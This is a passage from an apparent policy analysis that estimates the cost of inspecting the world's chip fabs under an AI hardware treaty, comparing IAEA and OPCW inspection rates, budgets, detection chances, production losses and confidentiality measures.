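Brookhaven's method requires choosing a unit to count, and the choice can change the estimate greatly. If each fab is treated as one enrichment plant, 300 fabs would need 23,700 PDI a year at the planning value of 79 PDI each. In 1993 each IAEA inspector averaged about 41 PDI, so this would take about 580 inspectors.

Now suppose a scanner corresponds to a centrifuge. The reference plant described by Goldston and colleagues has 80 cascades of about 1,000 centrifuges each. If 79 PDI are enough for those 80,000 machines, 5,000 scanners need:

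79 ÷ 80,000 × 5,000 = 4.9 PDI a year

By this estimate, one inspector could check all the world's scanners in a week, which is absurd. Brookhaven's figure of 79 PDI was not meant for a plant of any particular size, but even if we assume a plant with a tenth as many centrifuges, the estimate for the world's scanners is only 49 PDI.

The second ratio fails because a single centrifuge produces so little. Each one in the reference plant does about 50 kilograms of separative work a year. Making enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb from natural uranium takes about 5,000 kilograms of separative work, so one stolen centrifuge would need about a century. But a single immersion scanner could expose the most demanding layers for a secret fab that makes tens of thousands of AI chips a year. Inspectors therefore have to account for every scanner, which they don't have to do for centrifuges.

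Inspectors at an enrichment plant do not check centrifuges one by one. The reference plant's 24 enrichment monitors would cover all 80,000 centrifuges. The inspection labour depends on how many places uranium enters and leaves the plant, and on how often inspectors have to check them.

Treating each fab as an enrichment plant is less absurd, but it ignores the differences between fabs. An operator could rearrange any centrifuge plant to make material for a bomb, but no rearrangement would let a fab with 15 old i-line steppers make an advanced AI chip. Taking inventory is also much quicker at a fab. Brookhaven allowed 25 person-days of inspection to verify the uranium at a centrifuge plant, whereas an inspector who checks 50 scanners a day could check those 15 steppers in less than half a day.

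A better unit is the visit. The effort at a site is then:

**PDI a year = annual inventory + (visits × PDI per visit) + upkeep of instruments**

The number of visits depends on what the site could make and how long a violation would last, and the sampling formulas can account for both. The length of each visit depends on how much inspectors have to check. A large fab might need 416 wafer checks a year, or 32 on each of 13 visits. A megafab with three times the output would need 96 per visit to meet the same target. Governments could measure the length of a visit before signing an agreement by running trial inspections at two or three fabs.

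### Three scenarios

The scenarios assume 20 sites with EUV machines, 80 with immersion machines but no EUV, and 450 with only legacy tools. These are round numbers near the middle of the site counts given earlier. The 550 sites hold roughly 10,000 scanners.

In the first scenario, every fab gets 79 PDI, the same as a centrifuge plant. This is the simplest way to extend nuclear practice, but also the most wasteful.

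The second scenario sets inspection effort by type of fab, but inspectors visit on a regular schedule and rely little on shared data. An EUV site gets 120 PDI, the top of the planning range for a centrifuge plant. An immersion site gets 42, Brookhaven's value for a centrifuge plant under lighter inspections. A legacy fab gets one annual count at 3 PDI, the value for a reactor's inventory.

The third scenario uses the graded scheme of random visits, supported by shared data. Inspectors make 13 surprise visits a year to each EUV site and four to each immersion site, and spot-check 20 legacy fabs. A visit to an advanced site takes 4 PDI, the same as a monthly flow check at a centrifuge plant. EUV sites also keep a full inventory of 25 PDI. Looking after the instruments and resolving alarms takes another 20 PDI at an EUV site and 4 at an immersion site:

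EUV: 25 + (13 × 4) + 20 = 97 PDI

Immersion: (4 × 4) + 4 = 20 PDI

Each PDI costs an estimated €26,000 for an agency that has to pay for its own headquarters. The number of inspectors is based on 35 PDI each, as at the IAEA today.

| | Every fab as an enrichment plant | Graded inspection | Graded, with shared data and random visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDI at each EUV site | 79 | 120 | 97 |
| PDI at each immersion site | 79 | 42 | 20 |
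| PDI at each legacy fab | 79 | 3 | 2, at 20 fabs a year |
| **Total PDI a year** | **43,450** | **7,110** | **3,580** |
| Inspectors | 1,240 | 200 | 100 |
| **Yearly cost** | **€1,130 million** | **€185 million** | **€133–204 million** |
| Equipment, included in the yearly cost | €87 million | €14 million | about €50 million |
| One-off start-up cost | €1,130 million | €185 million | €330–400 million |

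In the first scenario, legacy fabs account for 82 per cent of the inspection days and most of the cost, though they matter least. In the second scenario, their share of the days falls to 19 per cent, and EUV sites are inspected more than in the first.

Several of these inputs are assumptions that no source supports:

- The nuclear values for days per site also suit fabs. Nobody has tested this.
- A spot check at a legacy fab takes 2 PDI.
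- Instruments and alarms take up 20 PDI a year at an EUV site and 4 at an immersion site.
- Monitoring one scanner costs €100,000 to set up, and a secure data link and servers cost €1 million per site. Both last ten years, and yearly upkeep costs a tenth of the purchase price.
- Ordinary equipment, such as cameras and seals, costs €2,000 per PDI. This is the IAEA's entire equipment budget divided by its estimated PDI, so it is probably too high for safeguards alone.
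- Before routine inspections begin, the agency spends a full year's running costs on hiring, training and planning.

The monitoring assumptions have the largest effect on the third scenario. If the EUV sites have the same mix of machines as the example fab, they hold about 1,000 scanners. Setting up monitoring for these scanners costs €100 million, and data links for all 100 advanced sites cost another €100 million. Upkeep and saving for replacements then come to €40 million a year. The start-up cost also includes €34 million for a first count at the 430 legacy fabs that inspectors would not otherwise visit that year.

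Shared data would mainly improve detection, and may not save any money. The third scenario needs 3,530 fewer PDI than the second, but each PDI avoided saves only about €6,000 in wages and travel. The total saving is €21 million, about half the yearly cost of the instruments. If headquarters stays the same size, the third scenario costs €204 million, more than the second. It costs €133 million only if headquarters shrinks in proportion to the visits, which seems unlikely for an agency that has just started receiving a stream of data from 100 factories.

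An agency would also have to pass through the second scenario to reach the third. If the monitoring system took six years to develop, the agency would need about 200 inspectors in the meantime, and might later have to move or dismiss half of them. The second scenario is therefore the best guide to the agency's early budgets.

### Which inputs matter most

The table varies one input of the second scenario at a time and leaves the others at their central values.

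| Input | Range | Yearly cost (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| PDI at each EUV site | 79–430 | 164–346 |
| PDI at each immersion site | 16–79 | 131–262 |
| Cost per PDI | €18,000–34,000 | 128–242 |
| PDI at each legacy fab | 1–9 | 161–255 |
| Number of immersion sites | 55–110 | 158–218 |
| Number of EUV sites | 15–25 | 169–200 |
| Number of legacy fabs | 300–600 | 173–197 |

The number of inspection days needed at each EUV site affects the total most. The high value of 430 PDI is two-thirds of the maximum that a safeguards agreement would permit at a large enrichment plant. The IAEA's 1985 plan used the same share at a smaller plant. If every EUV site needed a permanent presence, at the 935 PDI of a large reprocessing plant, the total would rise to about €610 million. As in the Brookhaven studies, the result would then depend mostly on how a few large sites are inspected.

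The number of legacy fabs has the smallest effect, although it is the least certain of the site counts. Doubling it from 300 to 600 adds €23 million a year, as long as each fab needs only one short visit.

The cost would be about €43 million if every input in the table took its lowest value, and about €845 million if every input took its highest. Errors are rarely all in the same direction, and if they are independent and combine proportionally, the range narrows to about €100 million to €430 million. This range reflects only uncertainty about the inputs, not the possibility that inspecting a fab is a different kind of job from inspecting an enrichment plant.

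Under graded inspection, cost rises more slowly than the number of sites as the treaty's scope widens. Inspecting only the EUV sites would cost €62 million a year. Adding the immersion sites would bring the cost to €150 million, and adding all 450 legacy fabs would bring it to €185 million. If every fab got 79 PDI, the same three steps would cost €41 million, €205 million and €1,130 million. Drafters who want legacy tools in the treaty can therefore afford to include them, provided the text allows lighter inspection of those fabs.

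Exempting memory fabs would save more. Memory makers accounted for 34 per cent of ASML's system sales in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. If they also account for about a third of the inspection effort at advanced sites, exempting them would save roughly €50 million a year. However, the agency would no longer be able to monitor the production of high-bandwidth memory.

Growth could also raise the cost. If ASML carries out its expansion plans, the number of EUV machines will rise from about 350 to about 585 by the end of 2028. If the number of EUV sites grew in proportion, from 20 to 33, graded inspection would cost about €225 million. The cost would rise less if chipmakers put the new machines on existing campuses, because inspectors could check them on the same visits.

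### Compared with the IAEA and the machines

The IAEA now uses roughly 9,500 PDI a year, with about 275 inspectors. Graded inspection of fabs would take three-quarters as many PDI. The first scenario would take more than four times the IAEA's current total, and more than the 35,143 PDI that Brookhaven estimated for the most demanding version of the weapons-material treaty. It would cost about two and a half times the IAEA's 2026 regular budget of €442.1 million.

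The IAEA's average effort per site offers a rough check. In 2024 it carried out verifications at more than 1,380 facilities and other locations, averaging about 7 PDI each. Graded inspection would average 13 PDI per fab, which is reasonable because many of the IAEA's locations hold little nuclear material or only items that inspectors can count. But 79 PDI for every fab would be more than ten times the IAEA's average, which is hard to justify when most fabs have only legacy tools.

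Inspectors would need seals and cameras in numbers the IAEA already manages. If they put four seals on each of about 2,050 EUV and immersion machines, they would have 8,200 seals to check. Ten cameras at each advanced site would add up to 1,000. Xinhua reported that the IAEA verified more than 24,000 seals in 2025 and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras.

Inspection would cost little compared with the machines. At the 2022 average price of €175 million, 350 EUV scanners cost about €61 billion. Graded inspection of the sites that hold them would cost about a thousandth of that each year. In 2025, customers paid ASML €8.2 billion to service and upgrade machines they already owned. Graded inspection of all the world's fabs would cost about 2 per cent of that, and the first scenario would cost about 14 per cent.

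In 2025, ASML's service business also grew by €1.7 billion (26 per cent), about nine times what graded inspection would cost each year. ASML attributes the increase to more machines in use, heavier use by some customers and more upgrades to EUV scanners already in fabs.

All these comparisons concern the agency's own spending. They say nothing about what fabs would lose in staff time, interrupted production or leaked secrets.

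### What the totals leave out

The scenarios cover only declared fabs. Dougherty and colleagues considered searches of undeclared sites separately, modelled on the challenge inspections in the treaty that bans chemical weapons. They assumed three a year in each of the eight countries, with ten inspectors for 12 days each time:

8 × 3 × 10 × 12 = 2,880 PDI a year

In 1996 this would have added less than 10 per cent to the cost of full safeguards. At €26,000 per PDI it would now cost €75 million, adding 40 per cent to the cost of graded inspection of fabs. A lighter version, with five inspectors for eight days, would need 960 PDI and cost about €25 million. Both versions assume that inspectors already have a suspected address, and none of the scenarios includes the cost of finding one.

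The totals also exclude inspections of scanner makers, which the agency would need in order to catch a machine that never reached a declared fab. If five makers each needed as much inspection as an EUV site, they would add 600 PDI and about €16 million a year.

Tracking chips after they leave the fab could be a much larger task. Nvidia and Huawei alone expect to supply about 7.4 million AI chips in 2026, by Epoch AI's estimates. If it cost €25 to register each chip and follow it to a data centre, the total would equal the cost of graded inspection of every fab. Inspecting the data centres would add to this, by an amount that depends on how many the treaty covered and whether inspectors had to check only which chips were there or also what the chips were computing.

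## Chemical industry inspections as a check on the estimate

The estimate of €185 million a year for inspecting the world's fabs is based almost entirely on nuclear practice. Chemical industry inspections by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) provide a check on it. The OPCW verifies compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states, and most of the sites it inspects are ordinary commercial plants. Its founders modelled it on the IAEA, as Wasil and colleagues note, but it visits industrial sites much less often. Inspecting fabs the way the OPCW inspects chemical plants would therefore take about a twentieth of the field work in the estimate, even though a single OPCW inspection takes more of the inspectors' time than an average IAEA one.

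### Four classes of site

The OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025) describes the treaty's three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Schedule 1 chemicals, such as the nerve agent sarin, have little or no peaceful purpose. Schedule 2 chemicals can go into weapons but have some legitimate uses, and industry does not make them in large quantities. Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene, can also go into weapons, but industry makes them in bulk. A fourth class, "other chemical production facilities", covers plants that make unlisted organic chemicals and may be able to make material for weapons. These plants resemble the fabs "potentially producing" AI chips in the MIRI draft treaty.

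The Convention's Verification Annex sets different rules for each class.

| Class of site | How the OPCW chooses sites | Minimum notice | Time limit at the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | By risk | 24 hours (72 for a first inspection) | Agreed for each facility |
| Schedule 2 | By risk | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | At random, with weights | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other production facilities | At random, with weights | 120 hours | 24 hours |

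The annex also caps the number of inspections a state must accept each year in the two random classes. The cap is three plus 5 per cent of the number of such sites the state has declared, up to a maximum of 20. A state reaches the maximum at 340 sites, and declaring more does not add inspections. If it had 1,000 sites, each would be inspected about once every 50 years on average.

Five days' notice would matter little for counting EUV scanners but would be useless for catching forbidden wafers.

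### What the OPCW does in a year

The OPCW's annual report for 2024 lists 5,502 declared industrial sites in 80 states (OPCW, 2025). Of these, 5,072 are large enough to inspect, and inspectors visited 200 of them.

| Class of site | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Average interval (years) | Inspector-days per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 | 20.8 |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 5.5 | 18.0 |
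| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 37 | 9.8 |
| Other production facilities | 4,441 | 137 | 32 | 8.3 |
| **All** | **5,072** | **200** | **25** | **11.1** |

The OPCW carried out another 200 industry inspections in 2025, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

An inspector-day in these figures probably includes more than time inside the plant. Otherwise, a 24-hour inspection that used 8.3 inspector-days would need a team of eight. It is more plausible that three inspectors spend nearly three days each, including briefings, report writing and perhaps travel. The unit is therefore closer to the IAEA's calendar-day in the field than to a person-day of inspection (PDI).

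The cost per inspection has to come from a budget that covers other work too. For 2026, OPCW (2025) approved €82.9 million in total, of which €33.2 million is for verification, and planned 210 industry inspections. Dividing the verification money by the inspections gives an upper limit of €158,000 each. But inspectors also investigate allegations in Syria and verify the destruction of old weapons, and in 2024 such work took 1,307 of their 3,530 days in the field. If 2026 brings as much field work as 2024, a fairer calculation is:

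€33.2 million ÷ 3,530 = €9,400 per inspector-day

€9,400 × 11.1 = about €105,000 per industry inspection

The OPCW's verification budget leaves out most administrative costs, so the cost per inspector-day based on it is too low. Dividing the whole budget by the same number of days gives €23,500 per inspector-day, which is too high because that budget also covers training and other help for member states. The IAEA's €12,000 to €17,000 per calendar-day in the field falls between the two OPCW figures, so the daily cost used in the fab estimate looks about right for this kind of organisation.

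The estimated number of inspectors looks less secure. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* puts the number of OPCW inspectors at about 100, which would mean each spends 35 days in the field, compared with 52 at the IAEA. Training accounts for some of the difference. Between October 2025 and March 2026, 53 OPCW inspectors spent an average of 19 days each on courses. At 35 field days each, graded inspection of the fabs would need about 300 inspectors instead of 200.

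### The same rates applied to fabs

The simplest test is to treat all fabs alike. If inspectors visited 3.9 per cent of the 550 fabs each year, as they do chemical sites, and spent 11.1 inspector-days on each visit, they would need about 240 inspector-days a year.

It is fairer to match the classes. Suppose EUV sites get the treatment of Schedule 1 facilities, immersion sites that of Schedule 2 plants, and legacy fabs that of other production facilities:

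EUV: 20 sites × 39% × 20.8 = 164 inspector-days

Immersion: 80 sites × 18% × 18.0 = 264 inspector-days

Legacy: 450 sites × 3.1% × 8.3 = 116 inspector-days

The total is about 540 days in the field. The table converts the nuclear scenarios' PDI into the same unit for comparison, again assuming that two-thirds of field days include access to a facility.

| Plan for 550 fabs | Days in the field a year | Yearly cost (€ million) |
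|---|---|---|
| Every fab as an enrichment plant | 65,200 | 1,130 |
| Graded inspection | 10,700 | 185 |
| Graded, with shared data and random visits | 5,400 | 133–204 |
| OPCW rates, by class | 540 | 5–13 |
| OPCW average for every fab | 240 | 2–6 |

The whole gap comes from how often sites are inspected. In 2023 the IAEA carried out an average of 2.3 verifications at each location, while the OPCW inspects an average site once every 25 years. Each OPCW inspection takes more of inspectors' time, 11.1 days against 4.6 for an IAEA verification, even though the hours spent on site are short.

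The OPCW can leave such long intervals partly because its inspectors have a narrower job. They check what companies have declared, and at most plants they draw up no material balance. In 2024 they took samples for analysis at only six of the 200 sites. Companies provide the information through national authorities, and the British authority collects it from about 350 organisations a year, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

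Checking a declaration is also most of what inspectors would do at a legacy fab. Under the scheme of random visits, they would visit 20 of 450 legacy fabs a year, or 4.4 per cent, not far above the OPCW's 3.1 per cent. At advanced fabs, though, inspections at the OPCW's frequency would rarely coincide with a forbidden batch of wafers. The chance would be about 6 per cent for a batch that spent 60 days in an EUV fab, and 3 per cent at an immersion fab. Under the graded scheme, the chances are 90 and 51 per cent.

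Judging by the chemical figures, some of the visits in the nuclear scenarios may also be too short. The third scenario allows 4 PDI for a visit to an advanced fab, but a Schedule 2 inspection takes 18 inspector-days, or about 12 PDI. With visits of that length, the scenario would need 8,200 PDI instead of 3,580 and cost about €250 million a year. Twelve PDI is probably too much for a site with 13 visits a year, because inspectors would soon know the site, whereas a team at a chemical plant may be the first in decades. Longer visits are more realistic for legacy fabs. If a yearly count took as long as an inspection of an "other" chemical plant, graded inspection would cost about €215 million instead of €185 million. Both of these higher costs are well within the range of €100 million to €430 million.

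The OPCW saves some travel by inspecting several sites on one trip. In 2024 it made 54 such trips, 12 of which covered more than one country. A compute agency could do the same at legacy fabs, where surprise matters less.

### Whether rare visits deter anyone

Several governments think the OPCW inspects too little. The number of industry inspections was 241 a year from 2015 to 2019, fell to about 80 in 2020 and 2021 because of the pandemic, and has not returned to the old level. India's *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025) called for 241 in 2027 and described this as a restoration, not an increase. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) also supported the return to 241. The budget provides for that number in 2027, but even the 210 inspections planned for 2026 are in doubt. *US arrears leave chemical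 weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported in November that the OPCW would pause operational activities in December because a quarter of its budget was missing.

Returning to 241 inspections a year would cut the average interval only from 25 years to 21. The more basic criticism is that most plants capable of making weapons material would go decades without a visit at any number the members have considered. The cap makes the intervals longest in the countries with the largest chemical industries. China's is the largest in the world. The OPCW carried out its 500th industry inspection there in 2024, according to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. That is about 18 a year since the treaty took effect.

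Rare visits may deter cheating because a plant's owner cannot know when its turn will come. The OPCW lowers the odds for sites it has already inspected, but they can still be selected again. The discovery of a nerve agent at its plant would ruin a company, so even a small chance of discovery may be enough to deter it. Under the formula from inspection games, a 3.1 per cent yearly chance of detection removes the gain from cheating if the penalty is at least 31 times that gain.

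A government may not face a penalty that large. Wasil (2024) recounts in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that the OPCW suspended some of Syria's privileges in 2021, but stricter measures failed in the UN Security Council, where Russia supported Syria and has a veto. The United States and China also have vetoes, so a low chance of inspection would do little to deter either, and five days' notice would make violations even harder to catch. The argument for rare random visits is therefore much stronger for legacy fabs, where a state has little to gain from cheating, than for advanced ones.

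### What the inspections have found

The OPCW had conducted 4,891 industry inspections by August 2025. In the 200 conducted in 2024, inspectors found mostly paperwork errors. They recorded no uncertainties about compliance, but 11 inspections raised issues that needed further attention, and after 108 they recommended adding information to the declarations. Three plants were found not to be subject to inspection because their declarations were wrong.

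A year in which inspectors find no violations is decent evidence against widespread cheating. If 1 per cent of the 4,441 other production facilities had been making weapons material, and inspectors always recognised it, they would have had a 75 per cent chance of finding at least one offender in their 137 random visits. If only one facility had been doing so, the chance of finding it would have been 3 per cent.

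Comparing records between states produced many more discrepancies. Of 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals above the declaration threshold in 2023, 567 did not match in the two countries' declarations. Scanners have serial numbers, so their records should be easier to reconcile. An agency's first lists would probably still contain many innocent mistakes, and each would take staff time to clear up.

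Routine inspections also reveal little about places that a state never declared. In Syria, more than 100 locations may have been involved in the former government's chemical weapons programme. In August 2025, experts from the programme told the OPCW of 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. Poor security delayed the inspectors' visit until January 2026. By then the cylinders were gone, reportedly moved to a scrapyard a month earlier.

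The Convention provides challenge inspections for suspicions of this kind. Any member can request one in another member state at short notice, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop it. No state has ever requested one. If members of a chip treaty never did either, much of the €75 million a year estimated for challenge inspections of fabs would go unspent. Other investigations would still cost money, since the OPCW's non-routine missions took 820 inspector-days in 2024, nearly a quarter of its field work.

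### The Uppsala comparison

Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied inspection across treaties to see what an AI agreement could borrow. Their article, which came out of a two-day research sprint in April 2026, uses a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre that covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that two-party treaties have the parties inspect each other 95 per cent of the time. Treaties with many members use an institution's inspectors 47 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for two-party treaties. Institutional inspectors rely on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often. All ten clauses that protect a state's own surveillance, such as satellites, from interference are in two-party treaties. The researchers think an AI treaty with many members should include such a clause too.

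These counts cover only what negotiators wrote, not which arrangements worked or what they cost. A chip treaty would also be hard to place in either group, because it might have many members but depend on two of them.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues see three weaknesses in the analogy with AI: the technology changes faster than inspection rules, industry pays AI specialists far more than inspectorates do, and AI hardware is harder to classify because the same chips serve civilian and dangerous purposes. They contrast such chips with sarin, which has no civilian use, but the contrast is weaker for the OPCW's industry inspections because nearly all the plants make civilian products and could be misused. A fab with immersion scanners poses much the same problem.

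They propose a new organisation, modelled on the OPCW, that would rely first on continuous monitoring of data such as electricity use and semiconductor exports. Inspectors would follow up anomalies and make routine visits to the most important facilities. Certain anomalies would also trigger a challenge inspection automatically, without a state having to make an accusation. They think states have not used their existing right to request challenge inspections when a suspected violator had a powerful ally.

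In a fab, a discrepancy in the balance of exposures could trigger a challenge inspection. But if 2,000 monitored EUV and immersion scanners each produced one false alarm every ten years, the agency would have to resolve 200 a year. Brookhaven's researchers allowed 120 inspector-days for a challenge inspection, so answering every alarm with one would take 24,000 inspector-days a year, more than twice the field work of graded inspection.

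## What inspections would cost the fabs

The €185 million estimate for graded inspection covers only what the agency would spend. Fabs would also have to prepare for visits and escort the inspectors, which might cost $7 million to $20 million a year in staff time worldwide. Stopping every EUV scanner for two hours on every visit could cost chipmakers far more, about €2 billion a year in lost output, but inspectors can do most checks while a scanner runs. The loss of trade secrets is the hardest cost to estimate and is likely to be the operators' main objection.

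### Entering the cleanroom

Particles far too small to see can ruin a chip, so fabs filter their air constantly. A production floor is typically a class 5 room under the international cleanroom standard, which allows at most 3,520 particles of half a micrometre or larger per cubic metre. Ordinary room air can contain tens of millions. The air is even cleaner inside the machines and the closed carriers that hold the wafers.

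People shed particles from their skin, hair and clothes. Before entering the cleanroom, an inspector would put on a hairnet, hood, mask, overall, boots and gloves in a fixed order, and then usually pass through a booth that blows loose particles off the suit. If dressing takes 20 minutes and undressing takes 10, an inspector who comes out for lunch loses an hour of an eight-hour day. Phones, ordinary paper and make-up stay outside, and any instruments would need wiping down before they go in. Some seals used at nuclear sites would be unsuitable because cutting their wire could release metal particles.

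An inspector would see little in the cleanroom, where carriers move along overhead rails and the scanners are closed cabinets with a nameplate, a screen and a port for wafers. An inspector would rarely need to touch anything except a seal. Part of an EUV machine, including the large laser that drives its light source, usually stands on the floor below, where the rules are looser and an inspector could do some of the counting.

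Escorts would accompany the inspectors throughout. At chemical plants in the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security hosts the OPCW's teams and helps companies prepare, according to its *Lessons learned from industry inspections*. Under guidance from India's national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors may question staff, examine records and ask for photographs. Escorts may watch everything and request copies of the information the inspectors collect.

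### Checks that leave the scanner running

Most of the checks a treaty would need can be done from outside the machine.

| Check | What it can show | Effect on the scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the serial number | The declared machine is there | None |
| Examining a seal on an outer panel | Whether anyone has opened the panel | None |
| Reviewing camera images of the wafer port | When carriers came and went | None |
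| Copying the exposure log | How many wafers it printed, and with which masks | None, once a data link exists |
| Measuring a wafer the fab has already printed | How accurately the machine aligns layers | None |
| Printing a test wafer | The same, under the inspectors' control | Stops production for minutes |
| Examining the light source, lens or wafer stages | Whether someone has upgraded the machine | Stops production for hours |

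Someone could move a serial number plate to another machine, so inspectors would occasionally have to look inside the machine. On an EUV scanner, this can mean letting air into the vacuum chamber. Engineers then have to pump it out and check the machine's focus and alignment before production resumes.

### What a two-hour stop costs

A stopped machine can cost a chipmaker "thousands of euros per minute", according to ASML's *Customer support*. ASML does not explain the figure, but a simple calculation for an EUV scanner gives a similar one:

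**lost revenue = hours stopped × wafers per hour ÷ EUV exposures per wafer × price per wafer**

2 × 220 ÷ 20 × €20,000 = €440,000

The scanner would have made 440 exposures in the two hours, enough for 22 finished wafers. The loss is about €3,700 a minute.

The figure of 220 wafers an hour is the speed of ASML's NXE:3800E, and its successor can process 260, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's planned Low-NA EUV machine price hikes reportedly frustrate TSMC*. The blog post *Semiconductor Math*, from Live in the Future, gives 19 to 25 EUV exposures per wafer for TSMC's 3-nanometre processes and 20 to 22 for its 2-nanometre one. The price is an assumption because chipmakers don't publish what they charge. Doubling it would double the loss.

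The result is closer to an upper limit than an average. A scanner that already loses a third of its time would make about 290 exposures, worth €290,000, in an average two hours. The fab might also catch up later if its other scanners have spare capacity. It loses sales only if EUV exposures limit its output, which is plausible because few companies would leave such expensive machines idle.

By the method above, a fab with 20 EUV scanners that finishes 3,500 wafers a day would lose €70 million for each day it stopped. An accident at Intel provides a rough check on this estimate. Tom's Hardware's *Deadly Intel Fab 28 explosion causes two-week shutdown* put the cost at $600 million, or about $43 million a day. The two numbers are reasonably close, given that Intel's figure may include repairs and its fab makes older 10-nanometre chips.

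### A year of visits

The table gives the yearly loss for a fab with 20 EUV scanners, assuming the graded scheme's 13 random visits a year and two-hour stops. Such a fab would be very large. ASML has estimated that a modern logic fab needs 9 to 18 machines of the previous model, and a memory fab 2 to 9, according to Tom's Hardware's *Fire at ASML Could Disrupt EUV Fab Tool Supply*.

| What inspectors stop | Machine-hours lost | Finished wafers lost | Revenue lost (€ million) |
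|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One scanner on each visit | 26 | 286 | 5.7 |
| Every scanner once a year | 40 | 440 | 8.8 |
| Every scanner on every visit | 520 | 5,720 | 114 |

Even the last plan would take only 0.3 per cent of the scanners' time. But stopping a single scanner on each visit would cost the fab more than twice the €2.5 million or so a year that the agency would spend on inspection days there. Stopping all 350 or so of the world's EUV scanners for two hours on each of 13 visits would cost about €2 billion. Stopping each one only once a year would cost €154 million, nearly as much as the agency's whole budget.

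Installing monitors could also be expensive for the fabs. The earlier estimate included €100,000 to set up monitoring on each scanner. If the work stopped an EUV scanner for eight hours, the lost output could be worth €1.8 million.

### Using scheduled maintenance

These losses would mostly disappear if inspectors opened machines only when they were already stopped. In 2019, EUV scanners were available about 75 per cent of the time, and updates accounted for about 10 percentage points of the remaining 25, according to AnandTech's *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime*. ASML aims for less downtime on its newer High NA scanners, with a target of 90 per cent availability by the end of 2026 and eventually 93 per cent, according to Bits&Chips' *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year end*.

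A scanner available 93 per cent of the time would be out of use for about 610 hours a year, which leaves plenty of time for a two-hour check. ASML already plans maintenance around its customers' production schedules, so a fab could tell the agency in advance when it expected to open each machine.

If scanners stop independently of each other, inspectors on a random visit to a fab with 20 of them have a 77 per cent chance of finding at least one out of use. Over 13 visits, they could expect to find about 12 of the 20 out of use at least once. But inspecting only machines that are already out of use would make surprise difficult, because the operator decides when to service a machine and could keep one with a forbidden upgrade running whenever inspectors were there.

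The agency could therefore use surprise visits to check wafers, masks and logs, which an operator can change quickly, and inspect the inside of each scanner once a year during planned maintenance. Seals on the covers would show whether anyone had opened them between inspections. An operator could remove an upgrade before the planned inspection, but only by breaking a seal or explaining why the machine had needed repair. The maker's service engineers also open these machines regularly, so the agency would need a record of their work.

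### Staff time

The best figures for staff time come from American chemical plants. The US Commerce Department's *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms* (2025) covers 21 OPCW inspections. Companies reported an average cost of $11,928 per inspection, including preparation and reports. The US government spent another $24,731 to host each one, mainly on escorts' pay and travel.

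The company figure may be too low. The same document allows 577 staff hours per inspection, which would cost about $32,600 at the document's hourly rate. Those hours seem to be based partly on mock inspections held before the rules took effect, so they may be too high.

The graded scheme has about 600 random visits a year: 260 to EUV sites, 320 to immersion sites and 20 to legacy fabs. At $11,928 to $32,600 each, they would cost the fabs $7 million to $20 million a year. Governments would spend about $15 million on hosting and escorts. The cost per visit should fall as staff who host 13 visits a year get quicker at it, but it might be higher if a fab brings in more lawyers and engineers than a chemical plant does.

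Inspection costs could vary widely between fabs. Brock (2000), in *Experience of U.S. Industry With Chemical Weapons Convention Inspections*, told Congress that the first seven American companies inspected had reported costs of $6,000 to $107,000. One company included the business it lost when it stopped production for safety reasons. Some left out costs that others included, such as practice inspections, and Brock's office could not audit any of the figures.

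### What a fab would want to hide

A fab's recipes specify the gases, temperatures, exposure doses and timings for each of hundreds of steps. Its layout reveals how many machines it uses for each step, and a rival could use that to work out the fab's capacity and where production slows down. Its yields reveal its costs. The masks are for another company's product, and the chipmaker has usually promised to keep them secret.

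Harack and colleagues describe a tradeoff between transparency and security, in which the information that proves a state's compliance may also make the state less secure. Counting a fab's scanners poses little of this risk, but checking what they print poses much more because inspectors need some information about the chips' designs.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has detailed rules for protecting sensitive information during inspections. The inspected state may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and, in exceptional cases, admit only one inspector to an area (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*). It can also limit chemical analysis to checking whether a listed substance is present. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is not hiding a violation.

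Plants use similar measures during routine inspections. According to Brock, companies covered pipe labels and procedure manuals, moved unrelated barrels out of sight and cleared sensitive data from control-room screens. Some prepared summary sheets because the raw production data would have revealed too much. All seven companies believed they had kept their secrets.

A fab could agree on a walking route past every scanner and cover the screens and unrelated equipment. It could also let inspectors choose a few covers at random to lift. A computer at the fab could compare each mask design with the treaty's rules and report only pass or fail. Both sides would have to examine the software before sealing the computer, and inspectors could occasionally test it with a design that ought to fail.

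Inspectors could review detailed records on site and take away only their conclusions. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* lets a plant keep sensitive photographs and plans locked on its premises. It also requires inspectors to request only what they need and to leave irrelevant facts out of their reports.

Covers would not protect every secret, because the treaty would require inspectors to know how many scanners of each type a fab has. Negotiating access could also weaken the inspection by giving a secret fab time to clear out its wafers. In a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host can take up to 108 hours after the team reaches the country to provide access within the site. The Convention partly deals with this by letting inspectors monitor the exits and examine departing vehicles.

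### Leaks and the nationality of inspectors

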